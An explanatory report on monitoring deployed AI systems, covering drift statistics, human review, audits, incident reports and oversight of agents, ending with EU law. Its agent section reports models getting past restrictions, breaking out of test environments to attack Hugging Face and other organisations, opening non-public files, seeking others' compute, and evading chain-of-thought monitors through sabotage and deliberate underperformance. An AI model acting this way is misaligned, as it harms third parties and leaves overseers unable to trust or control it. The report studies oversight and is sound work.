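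Human review sometimes works, and researchers increasingly know why. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators identified the errors of automated systems. They also describe a method in which the software gives a set of possible answers that is very likely to include the right one. The software decides when the set contains only one answer, and a person chooses when there are several. On certain tasks, this has made the joint decisions more accurate. Training can also help by letting reviewers practise on errors before they meet real ones. A lending study by HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, concludes that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases.

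Some of the remedies are expensive. A reviewer who decides before she sees the software's answer is less likely to lean towards it, but she then has to do the whole job herself and compare the two answers. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because of this extra work. An organisation that bought software to save labour may not want to pay for that much checking.

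The reply shows that a good review is possible, but Green is criticising the reviews that organisations actually run. He wants evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do so, and nothing in the reply contradicts that. In the benefits example, the agency could estimate d and w by mixing old cases into the reviewer's queue, including some where an appeal has already shown that the software was wrong. Telling her the results would give her the feedback that the recruiters and lenders said they lacked.

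An agency can plant only a limited number of errors. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing the number of failures that operators see, because they would stop trusting the machine. A reviewer who knows about the test cases may also be more alert than usual. If she still misses most of the planted errors, the agency can no longer use her review to justify running the software, and has to improve it or stop using it for those decisions.

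## How does monitoring detect that a deployed system has gone wrong?

A reviewer who checks cases one at a time cannot easily tell that a system's error rate has risen from 5% to 7%. Somebody has to monitor the system to detect the change, by measuring it regularly after launch and comparing the results over many cases.

A system can go wrong even if nobody touches its code, because its users, its data or the world around it may change. Such a failure can be hard to notice. If a lending model starts to misjudge self-employed people, every applicant still gets a score and the website works as before, whereas a server breakdown stops the website and customers phone the bank.

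### From expected behaviour to a response

The bank has to state what it expects of its lending model in measurable terms before it can detect a fault. Staff can check a target such as "no more than 5% of approved loans should default within a year", but "lend responsibly" is too vague to measure. The bank also needs a baseline, which is a period or set of cases to compare later results with. The tests before launch are an obvious choice, but if the test data came from the spring, staff may mistake ordinary Christmas borrowing for a fault.

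Next, the bank has to keep a log. For each application, it should record the inputs, the model version, the score, the threshold, the decision, any change by a loan officer and, eventually, whether the customer repaid. Without the version number, nobody can tell whether a jump in refusals came from a change in applicants or from an update to the model. The log also contains private details, so the bank has to decide who may read it.

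Software compares the log with the baseline at set intervals and alerts a staff member if the difference passes a limit. If the limit is too low, staff get so many alerts that they stop reading them. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers, tool websites and other sources on monitoring, and 15 of these described trouble with alerts and the limits that trigger them.

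After an alert, staff still have to find the cause. If the average income of applicants has fallen by a fifth, an advertising campaign may have brought in students, or a new version of the online form may be recording an empty income box as zero. If the campaign is the cause, the bank should test the model on students and perhaps retrain it. If the form is the cause, retraining would train the model to predict that people with no income will repay their loans. Naveed and colleagues found that tracing a fault to its origin was the most commonly reported difficulty, appearing in 31 sources, and that few available tools helped with it.

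Finally, somebody has to act. The bank might repair the data, go back to an earlier version of the model, send doubtful cases to staff or switch the system off. Most of the automated responses that Naveed and colleagues found either blocked unacceptable output or retrained the model, and neither would fix a broken form. An alarm is also of little use unless somebody has the authority and the will to respond, as the long delay in pausing Australia's unlawful benefit cancellations showed.

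### Measuring a change in the inputs

Drift can be a change in the inputs or a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives medical examples of both. In input drift, also known as covariate shift, a hospital may start to treat a different mix of patients, but the same symptoms still point to the same illness. In concept drift, the patients may look the same as before, but a new clinical guideline changes what happens to them. The paper also describes label shift, in which an outcome becomes more or less common, as flu does with the seasons, but each illness still produces the same symptoms.

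Banks often look for input drift with the population stability index (PSI). Staff sort applicants into bins, for example by predicted risk, and compare the share in each bin now (*a*, for actual) with the share in the baseline (*e*, for expected):

PSI = Σ (a − e) · ln(a/e)

Suppose each of four bins held 25% of applicants in the baseline, and the shares are now 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

| Predicted risk | e | a | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
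|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.25 | 0.40 | +0.15 | +0.470 | 0.071 |
| Fairly low | 0.25 | 0.30 | +0.05 | +0.182 | 0.009 |
| Fairly high | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| Highest | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.916 | 0.137 |
| Total | | | | | 0.23 |

The two factors in each row always have the same sign, so a rise in one bin can't cancel out a fall in another.

Whether 0.23 should worry the bank depends on its rule of thumb. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the common rule that a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial change. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, reports that financial firms typically treat anything above 0.2 as significant. A value of 0.23 could therefore set off an alarm at one bank but not at another.

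Neither rule adjusts for the number of applicants. With ten bins, a large baseline and only 100 new applicants, chance alone gives an average index of nearly 0.1, while with 10,000 new applicants it gives less than 0.001. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) describes a simulated shift chosen to have an index of about 0.25, but the index fell below the 0.25 cut-off in 27.5% of the simulated data sets. The formula also gives infinity if a bin is empty in one of the two periods.

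The index also depends on the baseline. If the shares in the table had moved to their new values in equal steps over 15 months, a bank that compared each month with the one before would never have seen an index above 0.002.

### Why a change is not the same as harm

The PSI measures how much the mix of applicants has changed, not whether the model's predictions have got worse. Suppose the model predicts default rates of 2%, 4%, 8% and 16% for the four bins, and these are correct at first.

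| Shares in the four bins, from lowest to highest risk | PSI | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% (baseline) | 0 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 0.23 | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | 0.23 | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25%, after a recession doubles defaults in every bin | 0 | 7.5% | 15% |

When the shares change to 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the bank has safer customers and the model is as accurate as before. If the order is reversed, the bank has riskier customers, but the index is the same. In the recession, the model is badly wrong, but the index is zero because the applicants look just like the earlier ones.

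Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 card transactions, to which he added drift. A combination of indirect measures detected changed inputs every time, but never detected a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes when the inputs stayed the same. The work is a simulation by one independent researcher, but this result does not depend on his choice of data, because a test that uses only inputs cannot find a difference if the inputs have not changed. Fraudsters exploit this by making fraudulent payments look like ordinary ones.

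Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should respond to harmful shifts and ignore harmless ones. Dolin and colleagues also make this distinction, using one test to check whether the data have changed and another to check whether performance has fallen by more than the organisation can tolerate. The second condition is M₀ − M₁ > τ, where M₀ is the performance before launch, M₁ is the performance now and τ is the tolerance.

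Input tests are still worth running because they don't require outcome data and can detect a broken online form within a day. But an alarm is only a reason to investigate, and a week without alarms doesn't prove that the model still works.

### How many cases does somebody have to check?

To measure errors directly, an organisation needs to know the right answer in a sample of cases. A benefits office can get one by having experienced staff examine some files again. The number of files depends on how small a rise in errors it wants to detect:

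n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the old error rate and p₁ the new one. The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test, which looks for a fall as well as a rise. The figure 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. For a rise from 5% to 7%, the formula gives about 1,030 files.

If each check takes 20 minutes, this is about 340 hours of work. An office that makes 1,000 decisions a week and checks 100 of them would need just over ten weeks. By then it would have made over 200 more wrong decisions than at the old error rate, and it would still have a one-in-five chance of missing the rise. The formula assumes that the office knows the old rate exactly. If the office has to estimate that rate from an earlier sample of equal size, it needs about 2,200 files from each period.

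An average can hide serious harm to a small group. If errors rise from 5% to 15% for disabled claimants, who make up a tenth of all claimants, and stay at 5% for everyone else, the overall rate rises only to 6%. To detect the increase, the office would have to check about 3,900 files from the whole population, but fewer than 100 from disabled claimants alone. It therefore helps to decide in advance which groups to check separately. Finding the affected group without such a list is an unsolved problem, according to Dolin and colleagues.

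### Testing again and again

Most organisations want to know about a fault before the end of the year, so they test repeatedly. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing is wrong. If the office runs 52 independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%, and the average number is two or three. If it tests ten measures each week, it should expect about 26 false alarms a year.

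The office could make each test stricter. If each weekly test had about a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of one over the year would fall to 5%, but each test would need about 2,180 files instead of 1,030 to be as likely to detect the rise. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that such corrections can be too strict when the tests overlap, because they don't account for how closely the results are related.

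One proposed method is a sequential test, which adds up the evidence as it arrives and lets staff check the results as often as they like. Suppose a bank measures a 5% error rate before launch and, allowing for chance, is confident that the true rate is at most 5.5%. It will tolerate a rise of one percentage point. After launch, the software recalculates a lower bound on the live error rate whenever new outcomes arrive, and it raises an alarm if that bound exceeds 6.5%.

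The sequential test uses confidence bounds that are valid at all sample sizes simultaneously, whereas an ordinary bound is valid only for a sample size fixed beforehand. If each of the test's two bounds has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the test runs for years.

This protection makes the test slower to confirm small rises. With the bank's figures, if the true rate rises to 7%, the lower bound has to come within half a percentage point of it, which takes more than 10,000 outcomes. The test should confirm a jump to 15% within a few hundred outcomes.

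Old successes can also hide a new fault when the test tracks the average error rate since launch. After 10,000 decisions with 5% errors and another 5,000 with 7%, the average is only 5.7%. One solution is to start a new test at every point in time and raise an alarm as soon as any of the tests does. The bank then has a guarantee about the average time between false alarms, rather than about the chance of ever having one.

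Researchers are still trying to make such tests faster or less dependent on outcomes. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) presents a test that tracks changes in a model's error when the right answers are unavailable. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) presents a method intended to detect harmful shifts sooner, on average, while still limiting false alarms. However, any method that estimates errors from inputs must assume some relationship between them, and concept drift can make that assumption false.

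### When outcomes arrive late

Customers usually notice fraudulent card payments within days or weeks. In medicine, the outcome may not be known for months or years. Solozobov calls this wait for the true outcome, or label delay, a "blind period".

The delay can be expensive. Suppose the bank makes 500 loans a month and counts a default only if it happens within a year. In January, the default rate on new loans rises from 5% to 7%. The first complete results arrive the following January, and the bank has 1,030 results about two months later. By then it has made around 7,000 loans, and about 140 more of them will default than would have at the old rate.

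The bank can look for earlier signs, such as missed first payments. Hospitals sometimes use readmission within 30 days as a stand-in for outcomes after 90 days. Dolin and colleagues warn that such proxies can be noisy and become less reliable over time.

Another approach is to estimate the error rate from the model's own scores. If 100 borrowers each have a predicted default risk of 5%, the estimate is five defaults. But if the economy changes and ten of them will default, the model still gives each a 5% risk, so the estimate stays at five. Solozobov notes that such estimates usually make a model look better than it is when the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed.

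### When outcomes never arrive, or the decision changes them

A bank cannot observe whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Suppose it receives 1,000 applications, approves 600 and sees 30 of those customers default. Its monthly report would show a default rate of 5% whether 100 or 300 of the 400 refused applicants would have repaid.

This makes the bank's monitoring one-sided. Defaults rise if drift makes the model too generous, and somebody investigates. But if the model becomes too strict, the bank lends only to its safest applicants, so defaults fall and the model seems to have improved.

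The bank could lend to a few randomly chosen applicants whom it would otherwise refuse. If 70% of them repay, and the bank gains £1,000 on each good loan and loses £5,000 on each default, it loses an average of £800 per loan. A hundred loans would cost £80,000, which is a lot for a small lender, but they would give it some evidence about its refusals. A benefits agency can do this more cheaply by checking a random sample of the claims that its model did not flag. Naveed and colleagues recommend comparing samples of both flagged and unflagged cases with later outcomes. A hospital can't withhold treatment from patients at random to see who gets worse, so it has to rely more on expert review.

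Decisions can also change the outcomes that monitoring depends on. If a sepsis model, such as Epic's, gives a warning and a doctor treats the patient in time, sepsis may never develop. The log then shows a warning without sepsis, which looks like a false alarm, so the model appears less accurate when doctors respond well.

When an organisation uses the results of its decisions to make later ones, it creates a feedback loop. Suppose 5% of claims are fraudulent in each of two districts, but an agency sends 800 checks to the north and 200 to the south. Staff find 40 cases in the north and 10 in the south. If the agency divides the next year's checks in proportion to the fraud it found, the split will stay the same. Each year's results will seem to confirm the original split, although it had no justification. An analyst could discover this by comparing the share of checks that found fraud, which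 is 5% in both districts. A manager is more likely to see the total number of cases found, which would mislead her.

### What organisations monitor in practice

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) surveys these problems, drawing on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The survey sorts monitoring into six categories.

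| Category | What the bank might check |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the model still predicts defaults accurately |
| Operations | Whether the service stays available and responds in time |
| Human factors | Whether loan officers understand the score and use it sensibly |
| Security | Whether applicants or outsiders can manipulate the system |
| Compliance | Whether decisions follow the law and the bank's own policies |
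| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system shuts a whole neighbourhood out of credit |

Workshop participants described a lack of trusted standards, and some were unsure what to measure or what to do about an anomaly. They also mentioned missing baselines, difficulty detecting drift, and a shortage of cases with known right answers. Records were scattered across computer systems. Monitoring costs money and needs skilled staff, and companies have little incentive to share what they find. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published research, so researchers may have neglected them. The report collects opinions and does not measure how common each problem is. It focuses on generative AI, including agents, which pose further problems.

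The review by Naveed and colleagues shows little evidence that monitoring tools work. Of its 94 sources, 78 presented a monitoring approach or tool. Of those 78, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests on stored data or in controlled conditions, and nine reported an evaluation in live production. The reviewers had excluded methods with no link to practice, so purely academic proposals do not explain the small number of live evaluations.

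Many of the 45 were product websites. A company may have good private evidence that its tool works, but some of the websites instead give a count of customers, which does not show that the tool finds faults. Laws that require monitoring don't solve this problem if nobody has tested the method an organisation uses to comply.

Only two of the 94 sources specifically monitored concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. An organisation that compares predictions with outcomes will also notice such a change, so the real gap is slightly smaller. Many more sources tracked changes in inputs or scores, which are easier to measure. No source monitored the whole system, from incoming data to the effects on users or the business.

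Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after launch.

### Audits from outside

Internal monitoring usually checks a system against the target its owner chose, so it would not have exposed the racial disparity in the hospital software that predicted spending; outside researchers found it. After deployment, auditors can therefore question the target as well as the results.

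*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes how much access different auditors usually have. A company's own team can examine the model and its training data. Trusted outside auditors typically get partial access, such as documents and controlled tests, while regulators may get partial or full access. Independent researchers and campaign groups usually have to work from inputs and outputs, and users can report what happens to them. Company staff know the most about the technology, but outsiders may see uses and failures that never came up in the company's tests.

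Two auditors can also reach opposite conclusions from the same data. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, discriminated against Black defendants because it wrongly rated them high-risk more often than White defendants. The tool's developer replied that a given score meant the same thing for both groups, and both claims can be true.

| | Group A | Group B |
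|---|---|---|
| People scored | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Later arrested | 500 | 200 |
| Rated high-risk | 500 | 200 |
| Share of high-risk people later arrested | 300 of 500 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Share of people with no later arrest who were rated high-risk | 200 of 500 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, but someone who will not be arrested again is four times as likely to get that rating in group A as in the other group. More data would not settle which comparison matters, so whoever commissions an audit has to choose a measure of fairness and defend it.

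An audit also goes out of date when the developer updates the model or the users change. Vadlamani and colleagues therefore want continuous audits, with statistical limits on how often a system may break a rule about fairness or safety. They admit that such rules are hard to state precisely, especially for safety.

### Incident reports

Monitoring and audits check for faults that somebody anticipated. Complaints and incident reports can reveal others, because people can report a problem without knowing what the operator measures. For example, an applicant whose surname contains an apostrophe may find that a bank's form rejects it, even if nobody at the bank planned to test for that.

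Several organisations, including the OECD and the Partnership on AI, compile reports of AI incidents from many sources into databases. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that each database uses its own criteria. One workshop participant added that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. A dramatic failure of a famous chatbot is therefore more likely to be recorded than many small errors in a benefits system. People may also not know they can report a problem, or may find reporting too much trouble, and companies have little reason to publicise their own mistakes.

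Discrimination may go unreported because each refused applicant sees only their own result. Even when people do report problems, no one can turn the number of reports into an error rate without knowing how many people used the system. Forty complaints from a thousand users would be alarming, but forty from a million might mean either that the system works well or that few people know where to complain.

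## Can monitoring keep pace with AI agents?

Suppose the bank replaces its lending model with an agent, a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools. The old model turned one set of facts into one score, while the agent opens the application, reads three months of bank statements, looks up the employer, emails the applicant for a missing payslip and drafts a decision. A log of inputs, scores and thresholds would miss most of this, so the bank needs to record every file the agent opened, every message it sent, what came back, and any reasoning it wrote. That record may run to hundreds of pages for one applicant, and somebody has to search it for the relevant page.

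### Steps that look harmless one at a time

Many controls on AI assistants check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. Suppose a bank lets its agent read customer files, write summaries and email outside valuers. If the agent reads 300 files, summarizes them together and emails the summary to a valuer, every step is permitted, but the bank has disclosed the finances of 300 people.

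OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar problem in a limited internal trial of a model that can work unattended for very long periods. Staff told the model to post the results of one task only on Slack, an office messaging service, but the task came from a public benchmark whose instructions said to submit results to a public website. The model spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions, then followed the benchmark's instructions. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cited it. Earlier models had given up at such obstacles, and OpenAI's existing tests had missed the new behaviour.

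OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions, called a trajectory. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

A long task also makes a serious mistake more likely, even when the error rate at each step is small. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of a serious mistake at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one in 500 steps is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%.

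An AI agent given the same instructions can also act differently from one run to the next. An auditor who reran the Robodebt calculation would get the same false debt every time, but a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, and a different word early on can change what an agent does later. When OpenAI replayed situations in which its model had misbehaved, it could not be sure that the model would misbehave in the same way again.

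A clean test is less reassuring when an agent will run far more often in use than it did in testing. If an agent gets through 300 test runs without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. Over 30,000 runs, that rate would mean 300 serious failures.

### More work than people can read

Anthropic has given a figure of about 30,000 agents running at once. If one person could follow ten of them, watching them all would take 3,000 people on every shift. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of computing a day on agents, and a tenth of the research staff were using more than $7,000 worth, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

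The best evidence of how this volume affects human checking comes from programming, where a colleague traditionally reads each proposed change, called a pull request, before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year, and they reached that target in the tenth month.

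| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The first row shows a 2.09-fold increase. The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because it had more developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99.

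By two measures, the software did not get worse. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automated reviews may have caught the errors, or human reviews may never have caught many. The researchers warn that their measures miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. A programmer can also reverse a bad change the next day, which is impossible with a sent email containing 300 customers' finances.

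*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) suggests that gaps in human review are concentrated among the heaviest users of AI. Throughout the study period, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with AI. This gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how much each contributor submitted. But for contributors who ran fleets of agents, the share of pull requests reviewed by people fell below 30%. That share was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so agents do not account for all of the difference between these contributors and others.

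Review is even more limited in open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of accepted AI-assisted changes received no review or comment from anyone but the contributor. Contributors with little stake in a project got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

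### How long before anyone notices

A useful measure of whether monitoring keeps pace is the detection delay, the time between an agent's action and when someone who can stop it finds out. Three incidents from 2026 give some idea of how long this delay is.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files | 18 June | August | 44 to 74 days |
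| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 7 to 9 days |
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Up to about four months |

Medicare is the American public health insurance scheme, mainly for people over 65. OpenAI told the government about the files on 10 September, 84 days after the agent opened them and at least ten days after the company found out. The 84-day delay matters more to the owner of the files.

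Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and four other services. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report on the incident. METR later found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. A person who spent half a minute on each item would need 583 hours, or almost 15 working weeks, to read them all.

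According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached real organisations during misconfigured security tests, with some breaches as early as April. The four months in the table are an upper limit on how long the breaches took to detect, since Anthropic may have known about them for some time before disclosing them.

Three cases are too few for a reliable average. They also make detection look better than it is, because a detection delay can be measured only for incidents that somebody has detected.

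### Software that watches the agents

Since people cannot read everything AI agents produce, developers use other models to read most of it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month after the Hugging Face attack, describes a monitor with several stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activations for every piece of text it produces and pass anything suspicious to larger, more expensive automated investigators. These examine the agent's actions, any reasoning it wrote and the whole sequence of events. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

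A made-up example shows why one stage is not enough. Suppose agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day and do something seriously wrong in 20 of them. The detectors catch 95% of these, or 19, and wrongly flag 2% of the other tasks, or about 2,000. At half an hour per flag, staff would need about 1,000 hours a day to review them. If an investigator first kept 90% of the real cases and dismissed 98% of the false ones, staff would receive about 57 alerts, 17 of them real, and could review them in under 30 hours.

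But the monitor then misses three serious cases a day instead of one. Random spot checks would have to cover about 63% of the day's tasks to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the three. The calculation also assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the same clue, a case that gets past one is more likely to get past the other. OpenAI's detectors may help because they do not depend on what the model writes.

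OpenAI says less about how often its own monitor is wrong. Before restoring access to the long-running model, it replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity, but it gave no rates. One missed command would have shut down every process the agent had power over if it had not timed out. In another case, the agent tried without good reason to access computing resources that belonged to other employees. Whether these misses count as low-severity depends on whether one judges an agent by the damage it did or by what it attempted.

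OpenAI has been more open about gaps in its monitoring. Before August, it focused monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run and test in which a model could use tools. It now requires monitoring of all such runs and tests for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model that summer. For Astra, the more powerful model it released in September, the rule covers all use with tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) extends the rule to customers' use of Astra.

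The extra monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not say what share of its total computing this is. A smaller organisation that runs agents on other people's models may have neither the money for such a system nor access to the activations. It would also have to bring its logs together first, and participants in the workshops behind NIST AI 800-4 had already complained about scattered records.

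OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting the activity. This seems a great improvement on seven days, but the target does not cover activity that the system misses. In those cases, the delay lasts until a victim complains or somebody comes across the evidence.

### When the reasoning gives less away

Much of this monitoring relies on the model's written chain of thought. Agents about to cheat on a test have often written in their reasoning that they would do so. Even if the reasoning is not fully faithful, a monitor can use it as long as it reveals misbehaviour. Researchers call reasoning that does this monitorable.

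OpenAI has published tests for tracking how well monitoring works. Their score, g-mean², is the share of bad cases that a monitor catches multiplied by the share of good cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, because it catches all the bad cases but clears none of the good ones.

Before Astra, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor, though it warned that this might not last. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the finding in Astra's system card, the safety document published with the model, that monitorability was significantly lower at most output lengths, even with the full context available. OpenAI reports that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include anything incriminating.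 When researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in tests without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected.

OpenAI gives two reasons not to overinterpret this. First, it found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, so evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little written reasoning. That fits the earlier finding that a chain of thought was more faithful when the model needed it to solve the problem. Second, most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. Without such instructions, Astra seemed to behave better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol did.

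That last figure has two possible explanations. The monitor would raise half as many flags if Astra misbehaved half as often as Sol, or if it misbehaved as often but the monitor detected half as much. The number of flags can't show which explanation is right, although flags based on actions are harder to avoid than flags based on reasoning. A week after release, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should consider that absence alongside the limits of monitoring.

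The news site Transformer highlighted a franker passage, in which OpenAI says it would probably fail to catch Astra if the model covertly tried to underperform. Such underperformance would also undermine the tests of monitorability. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already doing this on safety work it dislikes. This is his suspicion, not a finding, though he is better placed than most to judge.

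Astra's design caused a separate argument because it uses "looped Transformers", which pass information through some of the same layers repeatedly, so that a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. If other companies follow and go further, people may be unable to read any of the reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard. He has a good case, because a developer that gives up a more efficient design to keep its model readable is at a disadvantage if its rivals don't do the same.

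### Pausing the work and letting outsiders in

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and used the time to strengthen its test environments and extend its monitoring. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. A pause prevents new incidents in the work it covers and gives engineers time for repairs, but incidents will be detected sooner after work resumes only if those repairs speed up detection. OpenAI itself decided when to pause and resume, while its chief scientist was calling for "extreme caution" across the industry.

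In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system for stopping individual jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it gives every research job an identity number, which the software that runs the models checks before producing any output. If a monitor cancels a job, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, all the jobs stop. The checks are outside the researchers' own code, which changes too often to hold them safely. The 35 seconds cover the time from the decision to stop an agent until it stops, but not the time it takes to notice a problem. Cancelling a job also cannot bring back a file the agent has already sent.

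Every research job that uses agents must also have an approved safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the work is safe enough to go ahead. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to run the job and gives critics specific claims to challenge. For example, if a safety case relies on a monitor to catch any serious misbehaviour, a critic can point to the tests in which Astra evaded one. The benefit depends on who can read the safety case and whether they can reject it.

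Outsiders now have some access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to examine four claims about OpenAI's models: that training did not reward them for working against their developers, that determined testing does not bring out such behaviour, that the models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Astra's results put the last claim in doubt. Apollo will have models from different stages of training, records of flagged behaviour and access to the monitoring systems, so it can look for cases the monitor missed.

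In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's offer to give evaluators the same access as employees. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the terms fall short of that pledge. Under the November agreements, each group gets the access that OpenAI and its assessment require. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence for their conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused, and how the removals affect its conclusions.

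Despite these limits, a team that can inspect the logs and report what it was denied is a stronger check than a company's account of itself. Until now, outsiders have had little beyond such accounts. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says that public knowledge of how far AI companies have automated their own research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary" releases. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that companies could report regularly, including some that would show whether oversight is keeping up. Detection delay would be a good addition, provided companies report the date the agent acted, the date they learned of it and the date they told the people affected.

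## What do the laws require, and what have they changed?

The European Union has two main laws on automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs how organisations use information about people. The AI Act, published in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses such as lending, recruitment and public benefits.

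The AI Act does not cover programs that only carry out rules written by people, so a European version of Robodebt would probably fall outside it. The GDPR's limits on automated decisions would still apply, because they depend on how a decision affects someone, not on the technology behind it. They could even cover a bank's one-line rule about how long someone has lived at an address, if the bank's website turned people down without involving staff.

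### When a person has to take part

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on someone or affect them to a similar degree. The GDPR's own example, cited in *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), is a website that automatically refuses a credit application. European regulators read the article as a prohibition, so it protects people even if they have never objected. The article allows these decisions only when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

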